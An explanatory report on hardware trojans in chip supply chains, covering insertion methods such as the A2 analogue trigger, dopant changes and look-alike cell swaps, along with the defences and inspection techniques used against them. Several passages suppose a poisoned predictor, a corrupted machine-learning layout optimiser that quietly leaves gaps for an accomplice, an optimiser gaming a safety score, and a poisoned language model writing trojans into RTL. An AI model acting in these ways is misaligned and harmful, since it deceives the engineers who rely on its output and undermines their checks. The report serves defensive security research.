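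Simulation is also getting faster, which weakens the case for skipping it. The same researchers report that Nvidia's software makes the mask calculations more than 50 times faster from start to finish, but it partly relies on trained models that stand in for the most computationally demanding steps. On the test chips they printed, edges landed 19% closer to their intended positions than with conventional methods. This is good evidence that the models are accurate in general, but it would not rule out a model poisoned to misjudge one rare shape.

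It is unclear whether any factory lets a predictor approve a layout without simulation. Xie and colleagues expect that models may partly or entirely replace some design tools, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues presented deep learning as an alternative for sign-off as well as design.

More likely, a predictor would choose which parts of a layout to simulate. Given 10,000 clips, 100 of them hotspots, the nine-layer detector from 2019 would flag 71 hotspots and 2,772 clips without defects, so engineers would simulate 2,843 clips instead of 10,000. They would miss the other 29 hotspots even without an attacker, and an attacker could make that number much higher.

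Engineers can check for this by also simulating a random tenth of the clips that the detector cleared. In this example that means about 716 more simulations, and the chance of hitting at least one of the 29 missed hotspots is $1 - 0.9^{29}$, or about 95%. An attacker can't avoid the sample without predicting which clips the engineers will pick. One hit would show that the detector had missed something and that the rest of the layout needs full simulation to find the other 28. If only one or two flaws were hidden, the sample would probably miss them.

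## How could a trojan be added to a finished layout?

The factory or a mask-making contractor could still add a trojan after the design company has finished checking the layout and sent it off.

An attacker who adds a trojan to a finished layout has little freedom, according to *ICAS* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2020). Making the chip larger would reveal the trojan. Moving existing cells to make room would force other cells and wires to move too, which could upset the timing or break the design rules. The attacker also has little time, because factories usually have to return the chips in about three months. The easiest approach is to fit a small extra circuit into gaps already in the layout.

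### What the attacker needs

The bottom layers of a layout form a grid of placement sites, and each standard cell occupies one or more of them. Designers usually fill only 60–70% of the sites, because the wires need room. The layout tool then puts filler cells in the gaps. These help with manufacturing but do nothing in the circuit, so an attacker could delete them without changing how the chip works.

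The attacker also needs free wiring tracks to connect the new gates to each other and to a sensitive wire. On a processor, this might be the wire that carries the privilege bit, which determines whether a program may run instructions reserved for the operating system. If other wires closely surround the sensitive wire, the attacker has no room to connect to it.

Most trojans must also keep pace with the chip's clock. Signals take longer to travel along a long wire, so a trojan far from its target may act too late. Attaching anything to a wire also slows the wire's signal slightly, which matters if there is no slack (time to spare in each clock cycle). *TroLLoc* (2024), a proposal for protecting layouts, lists open sites, free tracks and slack as resources that defenders should remove.

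### Measuring a layout's exposure

Trippel and colleagues built a program, ICAS (short for IC Attack Surface), that measures how much of this a layout offers.

1. Engineers mark the sensitive signals in the RTL. The program finds the matching wires in the finished layout and adds the wires that feed them, up to two steps back, because an attacker could also change a signal from there.
2. It groups neighbouring open sites into regions and records the size of each. Sites that hold filler cells count as open.
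3. For each sensitive wire, it measures net blockage, the share of the wire's surroundings that other components already occupy:

$$B = \tfrac{2}{3}S + \tfrac{1}{3}A$$

Here $S$ is the blocked share on the wire's own layer and $A$ is the blocked share directly above and below. The weights reflect that four of a wire's six sides are on its own layer.

4. It finds the shortest distance from each region to an unblocked part of each sensitive wire.
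5. It counts the pairs of one region and one wire that would suit a particular trojan. The region must be large enough and the wire less than 100% blocked. If the trojan has to keep pace with the clock, the distance must also be no more than three standard deviations above the average length of the chip's wires.

In an example with invented numbers, a tiny processor layout has three open regions and three sensitive wires, P, Q and R. P's surroundings are 70% blocked on its own layer and 85% blocked on the layers above and below, so its net blockage is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 70 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 85 = 75\%$. Q is 60% blocked and R is 100% blocked, so only P and Q are usable. The average wire is 40 micrometres long with a standard deviation of 30, so the distance limit is $40 + 3\times 30 = 130$ micrometres.

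| Open region | Size (sites) | Distance to P (micrometres) | Distance to Q (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 90 |
| 2 | 400 | 60 | 150 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 200 | 110 |

The next table applies the counting rule to three trojans from the ICAS study, using their real sizes. One of them, A2, has an analogue trigger and is described below.

| Trojan | Sites needed | Limited by distance? | Ways to insert it | After filling regions 1 and 2 | After enclosing P and Q |
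|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 20 | No | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Small digital trojan that raises a program's privileges | 342 | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A2 rebuilt from ordinary gates | 1,444 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the two regions nearest to P are filled, all three trojans can still be added using region 3. Completely surrounding both wires stops all three, even though the open space remains. A fourth trojan in the study, which leaks an encryption key, does not fit in this layout because it needs 2,553 open sites and there are only 1,925 in total.

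Trippel and colleagues ran the program on 60 layouts of the OR1200, an open-source processor, in 45-nanometre technology. They varied how tightly the layout tool packed the cells, the clock speed and how quickly signals had to switch. Denser packing left fewer large gaps, but even the best layouts had some. Packing cells to 90% density also makes it hard for designers to meet timing targets, because the tool has no room to enlarge cells or add new ones. Requiring faster switching helped in some layouts but made little difference at high clock speeds.

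The count is only a rough measure of risk. It does not account for power supply or interference between wires, so it may include places where a trojan would not work. It also leaves out trojans split between several regions, which are harder to add but possible. The program does not measure attacks that remove circuitry or swap a cell for one that looks similar.

### Defending the gaps

Some researchers have proposed filling the gaps with self-test circuits, so that a chip fails its tests if the factory removes them to make room for a trojan. Filling every gap is impractical because the added circuits need wires too, so later versions fill only the gaps closest to sensitive logic. Trippel and colleagues applied one of these versions to the OR1200 and two accelerators, one for encryption and one for signal processing. It reduced but did not eliminate the ways to insert a trojan. Even the effective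 defences they studied left between tens and thousands of ways to insert one.

*Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022) adds that some of these fillings need more input pins as the filled area grows, and pins take up a lot of expensive silicon. One proposed defence moves the empty sites around so that no large gap remains, but the paper argues that an attacker could trivially move them back. This seems to conflict with ICAS's assumption that moving cells is extremely difficult. Both could be true in different parts of a layout, since sliding a few cells along a row disturbs far less than rearranging a crowded block. If so, ICAS underestimates what a patient attacker could do.

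Another approach, described in *T-TER* (2019), is to surround sensitive wires with guard wires that block the points where a trojan could attach and are designed so that tampering leaves evidence. The invented layout shows why this could work better than filling. However, it protects only the wires that designers mark, and on a real chip they would also have to mark and guard the wires that feed the sensitive ones.

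A third defence, logic locking, adds gates that make the circuit work correctly only after its owner loads a secret key. The factory never receives the key, so it would find it harder to work out what each part of the circuit does and which part to attack. *TroLLoc* combines locking with changes to the layout. It also argues that researchers should test defences by inserting trojans, because an estimate of vulnerability may miss what a determined attacker would try.

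### Attackers against defenders

Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) report the largest test of this kind in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, first published online in December 2024. Four competing teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to harden a set of representative layouts. Three experts in hardware security and chip design then tried to insert various trojans, and developed new methods as the defences improved. Both sides used 7-nanometre technology and industry-grade tools.

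The organisers wanted defences that a chip company could use, so they rejected any hardened layout with a timing or design-rule violation. They also barred both sides from exploiting filler cells and spare cells (unused gates that designers scatter around a chip for late repairs). Otherwise, an attacker could delete fillers to gain space, and a defender could appear to close every gap by adding more fillers.

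Even the most optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. This is better evidence than the ICAS counts because people inserted the trojans, and did so on a much newer technology. The ban on fillers probably made the attackers' task harder than a real factory's, since a factory could delete fillers. But it also denied the defenders one of their main tools, and a company that combined tamper-evident filling with careful layout might do better than these teams. The contest tested only insertion, not whether the customer would have found the trojans in the finished chips.

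In 2025 the contest's organisers released the layouts, trojans and scoring software. *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure* (2025) proposes a way to harden layouts against trojans, probing and other attacks without reducing performance.

### A trojan the size of a gate

Digital triggers take up space because they need gates to recognise a pattern or count events. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker could count with stored electric charge instead. The trigger stores a little charge each time a chosen wire switches, and the charge slowly leaks away. Ordinary software switches the wire too rarely for the charge to build up. A program written to switch the wire rapidly builds up enough charge to activate the trojan, which then sets the privilege bit and gives that program full control of the processor.

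The researchers manufactured an OR1200 containing the trojan in 65-nanometre technology. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it at any of those temperatures. The same trojan built from standard digital gates would have needed 91 cells, while the analogue trigger was about the size of one or two cells. It slowed the wire it was attached to by about 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds. According to simulations, it used at most half a microwatt, which is hard to detect because the processor's measured power varied by up to 3 microwatts either way.

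The A2 trojan is so small that it easily fit into the layout, even though the layout already used 80% of its sites. Making a layout denser is therefore a poor defence against A2. Guard wires are more promising, because the trojan still has to connect to both the privilege bit and a wire that supplies its charge. A processor could also monitor its most sensitive signals and stop any program that makes one of them switch abnormally often.

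Digital simulation would not reveal A2, because it treats every wire as either 0 or 1 and ignores the levels of charge in between. Simulating a whole processor's electrical behaviour in enough detail is impractical, so Yang and colleagues had to make a chip to prove that their attack worked.

The researchers had laid out the processor themselves, so they knew which wire was which. A factory would have to work this out from unlabeled shapes. They expect that a factory could do this, because ordinary verification software can convert a layout back into a netlist, and they found the privilege bit in a netlist without meaningful names. But the OR1200 is small and its design is public. A large, confidential chip would take much longer to understand, and the three-month deadline would matter more.

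### Changes below the wiring

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) describes a trojan that adds no components or wires. Factories add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to regions of the silicon to make those regions conduct as a transistor needs. By changing the dopant in a few places, a factory can make a logic gate always output 1. The metal, the polysilicon (which forms the transistors' gates) and the outlines of the transistors stay the same.

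The main example in "Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" is the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which programs use to make secret keys. The generator computes its output from two stored 128-bit values that should both be unpredictable. The trojan fixes all of one value and 96 bits of the other, so the output depends on only 32 random bits. An attacker who knows the fixed bits could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests from NIST, the US standards agency. The generator's built-in self-test, which compares a checksum with a stored value, can also miss the change.

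The second example changed the power consumption of two gates in an encryption circuit built to resist attackers who measure its power use. For some inputs, one kind of altered gate used about 120 femtojoules instead of about 67. The circuit still computed the right answers and resisted many common power attacks, but someone who knew about the change could recover the key.

Both examples were designs rather than manufactured chips. Becker and colleagues think the hardest parts for a real attacker would be understanding the circuit and learning how the customer tests it.

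Yang and colleagues also point out that a doping change can only alter existing circuitry, so it is hard to give it an elaborate trigger, and a trojan that is always active is easier for tests to catch. This matters less when the target has no single correct output. For example, a tester can't know which number a random number generator should have produced, so a weakened generator can run all the time without giving a wrong answer.

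### Does machine-learning layout change the odds?

No published experiment seems to have compared how much room for a trojan remains in layouts made with and without machine learning. Eslami, Knechtel and colleagues (2023), who ran an earlier contest on securing layouts, note that design tools traditionally optimise only power, performance and area. A model trained on those goals is not trained to avoid leaving gaps that a trojan could use. There are plausible arguments that its layouts would have more gaps than those made without machine learning, and plausible arguments that they would have fewer.

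An optimiser rewarded for small area will probably pack cells more tightly. If it raised the share of occupied sites from 65% to 80%, the open share would fall by 43%, from 35% to 20%. An optimiser that saves power by using slower, smaller cells would use up timing slack. Both changes would make large digital trojans harder to insert.

Some optimisers are rewarded for spreading a design out. Google's macro-placement method, for example, is penalised for congestion and density, so it favours layouts with free routing tracks, which an attacker could also use. Its penalty for long wires might partly offset this, because shorter wires offer fewer places to attach a trojan. The balance would depend on the weights the engineers chose. These effects would matter little for the A2 trojan, which fits almost anywhere, or for doping changes, which need no extra space.

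A corrupted optimiser could also leave a gap beside a sensitive wire so that someone at the factory could insert a trojan there. The usual sign-off checks would pass the layout because a gap is legal, but ICAS would count the gap if the engineers had marked that wire as sensitive.

Anyone with the design tools could test these arguments by laying out the same netlist with and without a learned optimiser, at the same clock speed and chip area, and running ICAS and the contest's trojans on both. Engineers could also add the ICAS count to an optimiser's reward. ICAS took between 38 seconds and 18 minutes on the OR1200 layouts, on average less than a tenth of the time needed to produce them. But as with predicted congestion, the optimiser might then produce layouts that only look safe, for example by leaving many gaps just too small for the trojans on the list, so someone would still have to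 try inserting other trojans by hand.

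## Can a manufactured chip be compared with its design to rule out a trojan?

Comparing a chip with its design can expose many of the trojans that a factory might add. It can't rule out all of them, because some standard cells that do different things look the same under a microscope. It also can't reveal a trojan that was in the design before the factory received it.

### Three kinds of golden reference

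An examiner who wants to check a chip for trojans needs something clean to compare it with. There are three possibilities:

- A golden chip is a manufactured chip that the examiner believes to be clean.
- A golden layout is the GDSII file that the design company sent to the factory. The examiner compares it with images of the chip.
- A simulated model is a calculation of how a clean chip should behave, such as how long a signal should take to pass through a particular chain of gates.

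Golden chips, which are known to be free of trojans, are hard to obtain because a clean chip works just like one with a dormant trojan. A laboratory can make its own reference by measuring a few chips, then taking them apart and comparing them with the layout. This destroys the chips, but if they match the layout, their measurements can serve as the reference for intact chips. A reference can also be simulated from the netlist, the layout and the factory's transistor data. In practice, all three references depend on the design files.

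A customer who buys a finished processor usually has no layout to compare it with. Few people outside the design company and the factory have the layout files, since these would help a competitor copy the chip.

### Fingerprints from power, fields and timing

A working chip draws power, gives off a weak electromagnetic field and takes a certain time to respond. A trojan's extra gates change all three slightly, so an examiner can compare measurements of a suspect chip with those of golden chips, which are known to be trojan-free.

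1. The examiner runs the same program on several golden chips and records their power use, or the field at chosen points above the surface, from moment to moment.
2. Software calculates the average and how much the golden chips differ from one another.
3. The examiner runs the program on the suspect chip and investigates if its measurements fall well outside that range.

Electrical screening leaves the chip intact. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that it is faster than detailed imaging, and so attractive for checking large deliveries, but worse at locating the extra circuitry.

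Comparison is difficult mainly because no two chips are identical, even when they come from the same masks. Suppose a chip has 3 million gates, and manufacturing variation makes clean chips differ in power use by about 2%. The Trust-Hub trojans that Xiao and colleagues counted averaged 21 gates. If every gate drew the same power, 21 more would add 0.0007%, almost 3,000 times less than the difference between two clean chips. Repeating the measurement averages out the instrument's noise but not this difference, which is a property of the chip. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) also notes that a very small trojan may be impossible to distinguish even when golden chips are available.

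An electromagnetic probe can narrow the comparison to the gates beneath it. If it picked up only 3,000 gates at a time, the 21 extra gates would be 0.7% of them, much closer to the 2% variation, but the examiner would have to test a thousand positions. Researchers disagree about how well this works. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) praises the method's fine spatial resolution, while *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) calls electromagnetic signatures spatially coarse, especially on chips that combine many subsystems. Both could be right, because a probe that isolates a small enough group of gates on a small test chip may cover far too many on a large one.

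A chip's timing can be compared with a simulated model instead of a golden chip. *LASCA* (2020) describes a method that adjusts the designers' timing model for voltage noise, then trains a neural network during chip testing to track how far the factory's process has drifted from the model's assumptions. A path that is still slower than expected may have a trojan attached to it. The method works only if the timing model describes a clean design. It would also struggle to detect a trojan such as A2, which barely slows the wire it taps.

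Fingerprints are therefore a reasonable way to check every chip for large additions, but they are weak evidence that a chip contains no trojan at all.

### Stripping a chip and photographing it

Imaging a chip with a scanning electron microscope (SEM) is much more precise than fingerprinting, but it usually destroys the chip. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from hardware and described the usual procedure.

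1. The laboratory removes the package around the chip, usually by dissolving the plastic in acid.
2. It often cuts through one spare chip first, to learn what each layer consists of and how thick it is.
3. It removes one layer at a time by polishing, chemical etching or bombarding the surface with ions. The surface has to stay flat, and the operator has to stop before damaging the next layer.
4. The microscope photographs each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles, because it can't see the whole layer at once.
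5. Software joins the tiles and lines up the layers.
6. Software marks the wires, transistors and vias in the images.
7. The examiner compares the result with the layout, or uses it to rebuild a netlist.

The equipment costs millions of dollars, according to Karadağ and colleagues. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparing and photographing a chip can take weeks to months and often produces hundreds of gigabytes of images.

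Software that finds wires in one chip's images often fails on another's, because the materials, sample preparation and microscope settings differ. Gehrmann and colleagues adapted an image model from Meta, using images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips. They measured errors that would change the circuit, such as wires that the software wrongly joined, broke, missed or marked where none existed. When they trained the model on seven chips, its error rate was 0.72% on other images of the same chips and 5.53% on seven chips not used in training. The best earlier methods they could reproduce had error rates of 4.44% and 22.25%, respectively. Training on all 14 chips lowered the rate to 0.62%.

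This is a large improvement, but if 0.62% means 62 errors in every 10,000 wires, a layer with a million wires would still have 6,200 errors. An examiner with a golden layout can check the results against it and look again wherever they differ. Without a layout, the errors end up in the rebuilt netlist, where they are hard to tell from the real circuit.

The chips in this test used technologies from 200 nanometres down to 20, so the result is weak evidence about the most advanced processors. Karadağ and colleagues describe a widening gap between academic research and modern manufacturing. They also tried to reproduce the key results of all 30 papers with published data or tools, and succeeded with only seven. Their review excluded papers that were mainly about trojans, but those papers use many of the same techniques. Companies and governments may have better unpublished methods.

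A quicker option is to grind the chip down from the back until the transistors show, which needs images of only one layer. The examiner can then check that each standard cell is the one the layout specifies, but can't see most of the wiring. To recognise the cells, the examiner needs examples of how each type looks in that factory's chips. In *Golden Gates* (Shi, Vashistha and colleagues, 2019), the designers add these examples to the chip as extra reference circuits and rely on built-in tests to detect changes to the wiring. The researchers report high accuracy on real images in a fraction of the time that full reverse engineering takes. The suspect factory also makes the reference circuits, so it might tamper with them, although the researchers say they considered such attacks.

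### X-rays and infrared light

X-rays pass through silicon, so in principle they could map an intact chip. A computer combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional image. A Swiss team reached a resolution of 4 nanometres this way, fine enough to capture the transistors in modern chips, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). Collecting the data for one image took 40 hours at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. An upgrade to the machine could in theory cut this to an hour. A year later, the same team wrote that such methods "lack the necessary throughput for large-scale microchip inspection" and proposed ways to speed them up in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025).

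Laboratory X-ray sources are far weaker. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains that the number of X-ray photons needed to image a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Imaging at 4 nanometres instead of 80 therefore requires $20^4$, or 160,000, times as many photons.

Researchers at NIST imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, at a resolution of 75–80 nanometres (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*). Their previous detector took about 240 hours for the same region. At the new speed, imaging a chip 1 centimetre square with circuitry of the same depth, 3.3 micrometres, would take more than 300 years. The researchers think they could have got a comparable image in under two hours, but at two hours per region the whole chip would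 still take about 63 years.

X-ray inspection is also more destructive in practice than in principle. Fonseca and colleagues thinned their sample until only six circuit layers remained, and deposited platinum on its back. *BeST* (2026) also thinned its chip, a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, before imaging part of it at a German synchrotron. A customer could not put either sample back into service.

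Infrared imaging is much cheaper. Huang (2023) describes Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) inspection, which shines light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres through the back of a chip and photographs it with a slightly modified ordinary camera. It works on the user's own chip, provided that the package leaves the back exposed. The wavelength is too long to show individual gates, but the pictures show larger blocks, so Huang suggests combining the method with self-tests that check the fine detail. A trojan would need extra circuitry to evade the self-tests, and the infrared picture could rule out an addition of that size, though not a trojan of a few gates.

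Doping trojans, which change the silicon without changing any shapes, would escape most of these methods. Some electron-microscope techniques can reveal differences in doping, but using them evenly across a whole chip would be expensive.

### Cells that look alike

An attacker at the factory could also swap one standard cell for another instead of adding anything. The new cell comes from the same library and prints normally, so the swap can be detected only from the cell's pattern.

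In 2023 a research team published SEM images, taken from the back, of four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre technology, together with their layouts. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), the team exchanged a few cells in each design and tried to find them by comparing the images with the layouts. It found all six exchanges in each of the three older technologies but only three of six at 28 nanometres. The team could not tell whether poorer images or more similar cells caused the misses. A better microscope would solve the problem if the images were the cause.

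Dorschel and colleagues separated the two explanations by working out what each type of cell really looks like and comparing the types directly.

1. From the back, the vias in a cell show up as bright dots. Software records the position of each one.
2. For each cell type, the software picks 50 examples at random, lines them up and keeps the vias that appear in most of them. This removes dust, noise and other faults in individual images. The researchers checked the results by hand and had to correct fewer than 10% of them.
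3. The software then compares pairs of cell types that have the same width but different functions. A cell of another width would not fit into the gap.
4. It lines up the two patterns so that as many vias as possible match, and gives the pair a score.

If the two cells have $a$ and $b$ vias and $m$ of them match, the score is

$$S = \frac{m}{a+b-m}.$$

The researchers illustrate this with two versions of an OR gate, which have 13 and 15 vias. Twelve match, so the score is $12/(13+15-12) = 0.75$. A score of 1 means that all the vias in both cells match, so vias cannot distinguish the cells.

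| Technology | Average score | Pairs scoring 1 | Most similar cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | XOR and XNOR (0.97) |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | Constant 1 and constant 0 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Four inverter–buffer pairs, one XOR–XNOR pair |

All seven indistinguishable pairs consist of a cell and its opposite, so the researchers call them "invisible inversions". A buffer passes on its input unchanged, while an inverter flips it. An XNOR gate gives the opposite output of an XOR (exclusive-or) gate. In the remaining pair, one cell supplies a constant 1 to other gates and the other supplies a constant 0.

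The chip that the 2023 team photographed contains 9,631 cells of the nine types in the 28-nanometre pairs, so an attacker would have had thousands of places to make a swap that the via pattern could not reveal.

This is strong evidence that sharper images of the same kind would not be enough, because the comparison had already averaged out most of the noise. Some of the matching pairs do differ slightly in the other visible structures, though it is unclear whether these differences would help tell the cells apart in practice. Dorschel and colleagues predict that the problem will get worse in more advanced technologies, but they had only four cell libraries, and only the 28-nanometre one was clearly worse than the others.

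Their metric also works as a detector. It flags a cell when another type fits the image better than the type in the layout.

| Technology | Exchanges missed, 2023 method | Exchanges missed, new method | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
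| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The paper's introduction claims fewer false alarms in three of the four technologies, but its detailed results show this in only two. At 65 nanometres the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The perfect detection rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the 2023 team did not choose look-alike cells for its exchanges. When the researchers simulated exchanges between the most similar pairs, the detector failed on the pairs that score 1. It also missed about half of the exchanges for two of the 65-nanometre pairs, even though none of those score 1.

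### A processor with two cells exchanged

To show what an attacker could do with this, Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor core, in 65- and 28-nanometre technology. They then altered the circuit that controls access to protected memory and other privileged functions. Exchanging three XNOR and XOR gates in one version, and two inverters and buffers in the other, made the circuit always grant access, which would give any program full control of the processor. The new cells fit the existing wiring, so nothing else in the layout had to change.

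The researchers checked the original layouts in simulation and did not manufacture a chip. They relied on the 2023 images to show what the cells would look like, since their designs used the same libraries. This is reasonable evidence for the 28-nanometre version, where the metric finds inverters and buffers that match exactly. It is weaker for the 65-nanometre version, because the paper says that the exchanged cells have exactly matching via patterns, but no pair in that library scored 1 on the metric. If the detector had an independent 50% chance of missing each of the three exchanges, it would miss all three only one time in eight.

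The trojan has no trigger, so it would be easy to find by running the chip. A test program only has to attempt a forbidden operation and check whether the processor blocks it. Dorschel and colleagues accept this and say that a version with a trigger would need many more exchanges and a more sophisticated design. The example shows that imaging alone is not enough, but not that such a trojan would go undetected by both imaging and a competent functional test.

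### Avoiding the look-alikes

Designers can remove most of the danger by avoiding cells that the image can't tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues told the design tools to avoid all nine cell types from the five indistinguishable pairs at 28 nanometres. This increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and worsened its timing by 0.047%. The factory still has the banned cells in its library and could still swap them in, but every cell left in the design has a pattern that differs from its opposite's, so the image would show the change.

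A company has to analyse each library only once. It can photograph an existing chip or, if it has access, use the factory's data on via locations. At 28 nanometres the analysis took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of manual review, not counting the imaging. The researchers also want factories to design libraries in which no two cell types share a via pattern.

The ban on look-alike cells works only if the design tool follows it. A corrupted optimiser could instead put these cells where they would help an accomplice at the factory. Anyone can check for this by searching the final netlist for the banned cell names, provided the layout matches the netlist.

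The remedy covers only swaps of whole cells. Dorschel and colleagues excluded changes to doping and other changes to the masks because they see no practical defence against a factory that can do anything. They also recommend protecting the layout file against undetected changes on its way to the factory, which is cheaper than looking for those changes in the chips.

### How many chips to inspect

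Destructive inspection reveals only what was in the chips that the laboratory destroyed. If a fraction $f$ of the chips contain a trojan, the chance that a random sample of $n$ chips includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the chips are altered, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the fraction altered.

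| Share of chips altered | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At one month per chip, a single laboratory would need almost 25 years to take apart 299 chips. Imaging only the back would be faster, but it would leave most of the wiring unchecked. Examiners may also miss the trojan in an altered chip. If they miss it half the time, they need 598 chips. If the trojan consists of cells that the examiners cannot tell apart, no sample is large enough.

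However, altering only 1% of the chips would not be easy for an attacker. Chips printed from the same masks normally share the same changes, so altering only a few would require a second set of masks, which is expensive and involves more people. If the attacker alters the only set, inspecting a handful of chips is enough. Small fractions of altered chips matter most when somebody swaps chips during delivery or the factory makes a special batch for one customer. In those cases, the customer should draw the sample from its own delivery without telling the supplier which chips it will choose.

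### The assumption of an honest layout

If a design tool inserted a trojan, it would be in every chip, so one chip would be a large enough sample. But the examiner would have no trojan-free reference to compare the chip with, because the golden layout, any golden chip and any simulation based on the design files would all include the trojan.

Dorschel and colleagues explicitly assume that the finished design is harmless when it leaves the design company, excluding dishonest employees, malicious licensed blocks and subverted EDA tools. This is reasonable for a study of factories and doesn't weaken the results. But even a perfect version of their method could not rule out a trojan in a chip whose layout came from an untrusted tool.

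If a corrupted synthesis tool puts an XOR gate where the RTL calls for an XNOR gate in the processor's privilege check, the layout will specify an XOR and the factory will print one. A microscope image of the chip will then correctly match the layout, so the comparison will not reveal the trojan. Banning look-alike cells would not help, because the image and the layout already show the same cell. Ordering the chip from a second factory would not help either, because it would print the same layout.

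Equivalence checking would expose this change without a microscope, though not one that a poisoned language model had written into the RTL itself.

In principle, an examiner could rebuild the netlist from images of the chip and compare it with trusted RTL. This would check the factory and the design tools in one step, but errors in reading the images would make it much harder than comparing files. It is more practical to prove that the layout's netlist matches the RTL and then check separately that the chip matches the layout.

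Without a trusted baseline, reading the images becomes subjective and error-prone, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*. Machine-learning tools may make this worse, because an unusual arrangement of gates could be a trojan or the result of an optimiser's search. An examiner with a clean layout can check whether a gate belongs there without knowing its purpose.

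## Can a trojan be found without a trusted reference?

Software can find familiar kinds of trojan in a netlist without a clean version to compare it with, sometimes very reliably. It does much worse on unfamiliar trojans in large circuits, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a circuit is clean.

Detection methods that need no trusted reference matter most when a language model or an outside supplier wrote the RTL. In these cases there is often no trusted design to compare the circuit with, so the examiner has to look for circuitry that is suspicious in itself.

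### Signals that are hard to reach

A trigger should almost never fire by accident, and a payload should rarely show. Trojan gates therefore tend to be hard to control and hard to observe, and software can estimate both from the netlist alone. The usual method is SCOAP, a calculation from 1980 that gives every signal three whole numbers:

- $CC_1$ is the effort needed to set the signal to 1.
- $CC_0$ is the effort needed to set it to 0.
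- $CO$ is the effort needed to make its value visible at one of the circuit's outputs.

The circuit's inputs have $CC_0 = CC_1 = 1$, and its outputs have $CO = 0$. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, but a single 0 makes it output 0. For an AND gate with inputs $x_i$ and output $y$, the rules are therefore

$$CC_1(y) = \sum_i CC_1(x_i) + 1, \qquad CC_0(y) = \min_i CC_0(x_i) + 1.$$

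Suppose a trigger fires when eight of the circuit's inputs are all 1. Its output has $CC_1 = 9$ and $CC_0 = 2$. Suppose the payload is an OR gate that combines the trigger with one ordinary input and drives one of the circuit's outputs. To see the trigger's value, a tester must hold the ordinary input at 0, which adds 1, and the OR gate adds another 1, so $CO = 2$.

*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* ranks signals by $\max(CC_0, CC_1) + w \cdot CO$, where the weight $w$ is between 0.5 and 1. With $w = 1$, this trigger scores 11, while a two-input AND gate that drives an output directly scores 3.

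COTD, a detector that Hassan Salmani published in 2017, uses controllability and observability to pick out unusual logic. It needs neither a golden chip nor training.

The numbers are quick to compute but only roughly indicate rarity. Widening a trigger from 24 wires to 64 makes an accidental firing about a trillion times less likely, but raises $CC_1$ only from 25 to 65. The calculation also assumes a tester can set every register's output directly, so it underestimates how rare it is for a long counter to reach its final value.

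Legitimate circuits can score just as highly. A circuit that recognises one memory address looks much like a trigger that recognises one data value. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) say in *ADVERSARIAL* that COTD produces many false alarms on test logic and clock gating, which switches off idle parts of a chip.

### How a graph network classifies a circuit

Researchers have also trained models on circuits with known trojans, hoping the models would learn better clues than people can write down. Many of these models are graph neural networks, because a circuit can be represented as a graph of components and connections. Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) built one in *TROJAN-GUARD* that takes RTL code as input.

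1. A program turns the Verilog into a graph. Each node is a signal, a constant or an operation, and each edge links a result to something it depends on. One encryption engine with a trojan became 20,446 nodes and 25,036 edges.
2. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes what it is, such as an exclusive-or operation.
3. In the "aggregate" step, each node collects the lists of its neighbours.
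4. In the "update" step, the network combines the collected numbers with the node's own list, using weights it learned in training.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 once for each layer, the network merges all the nodes' lists into one and uses it to classify the design as clean or infected.

In symbols, if $h_v^{(t)}$ is the list for node $v$ after $t$ rounds and $N_v$ is the set of its neighbours, then

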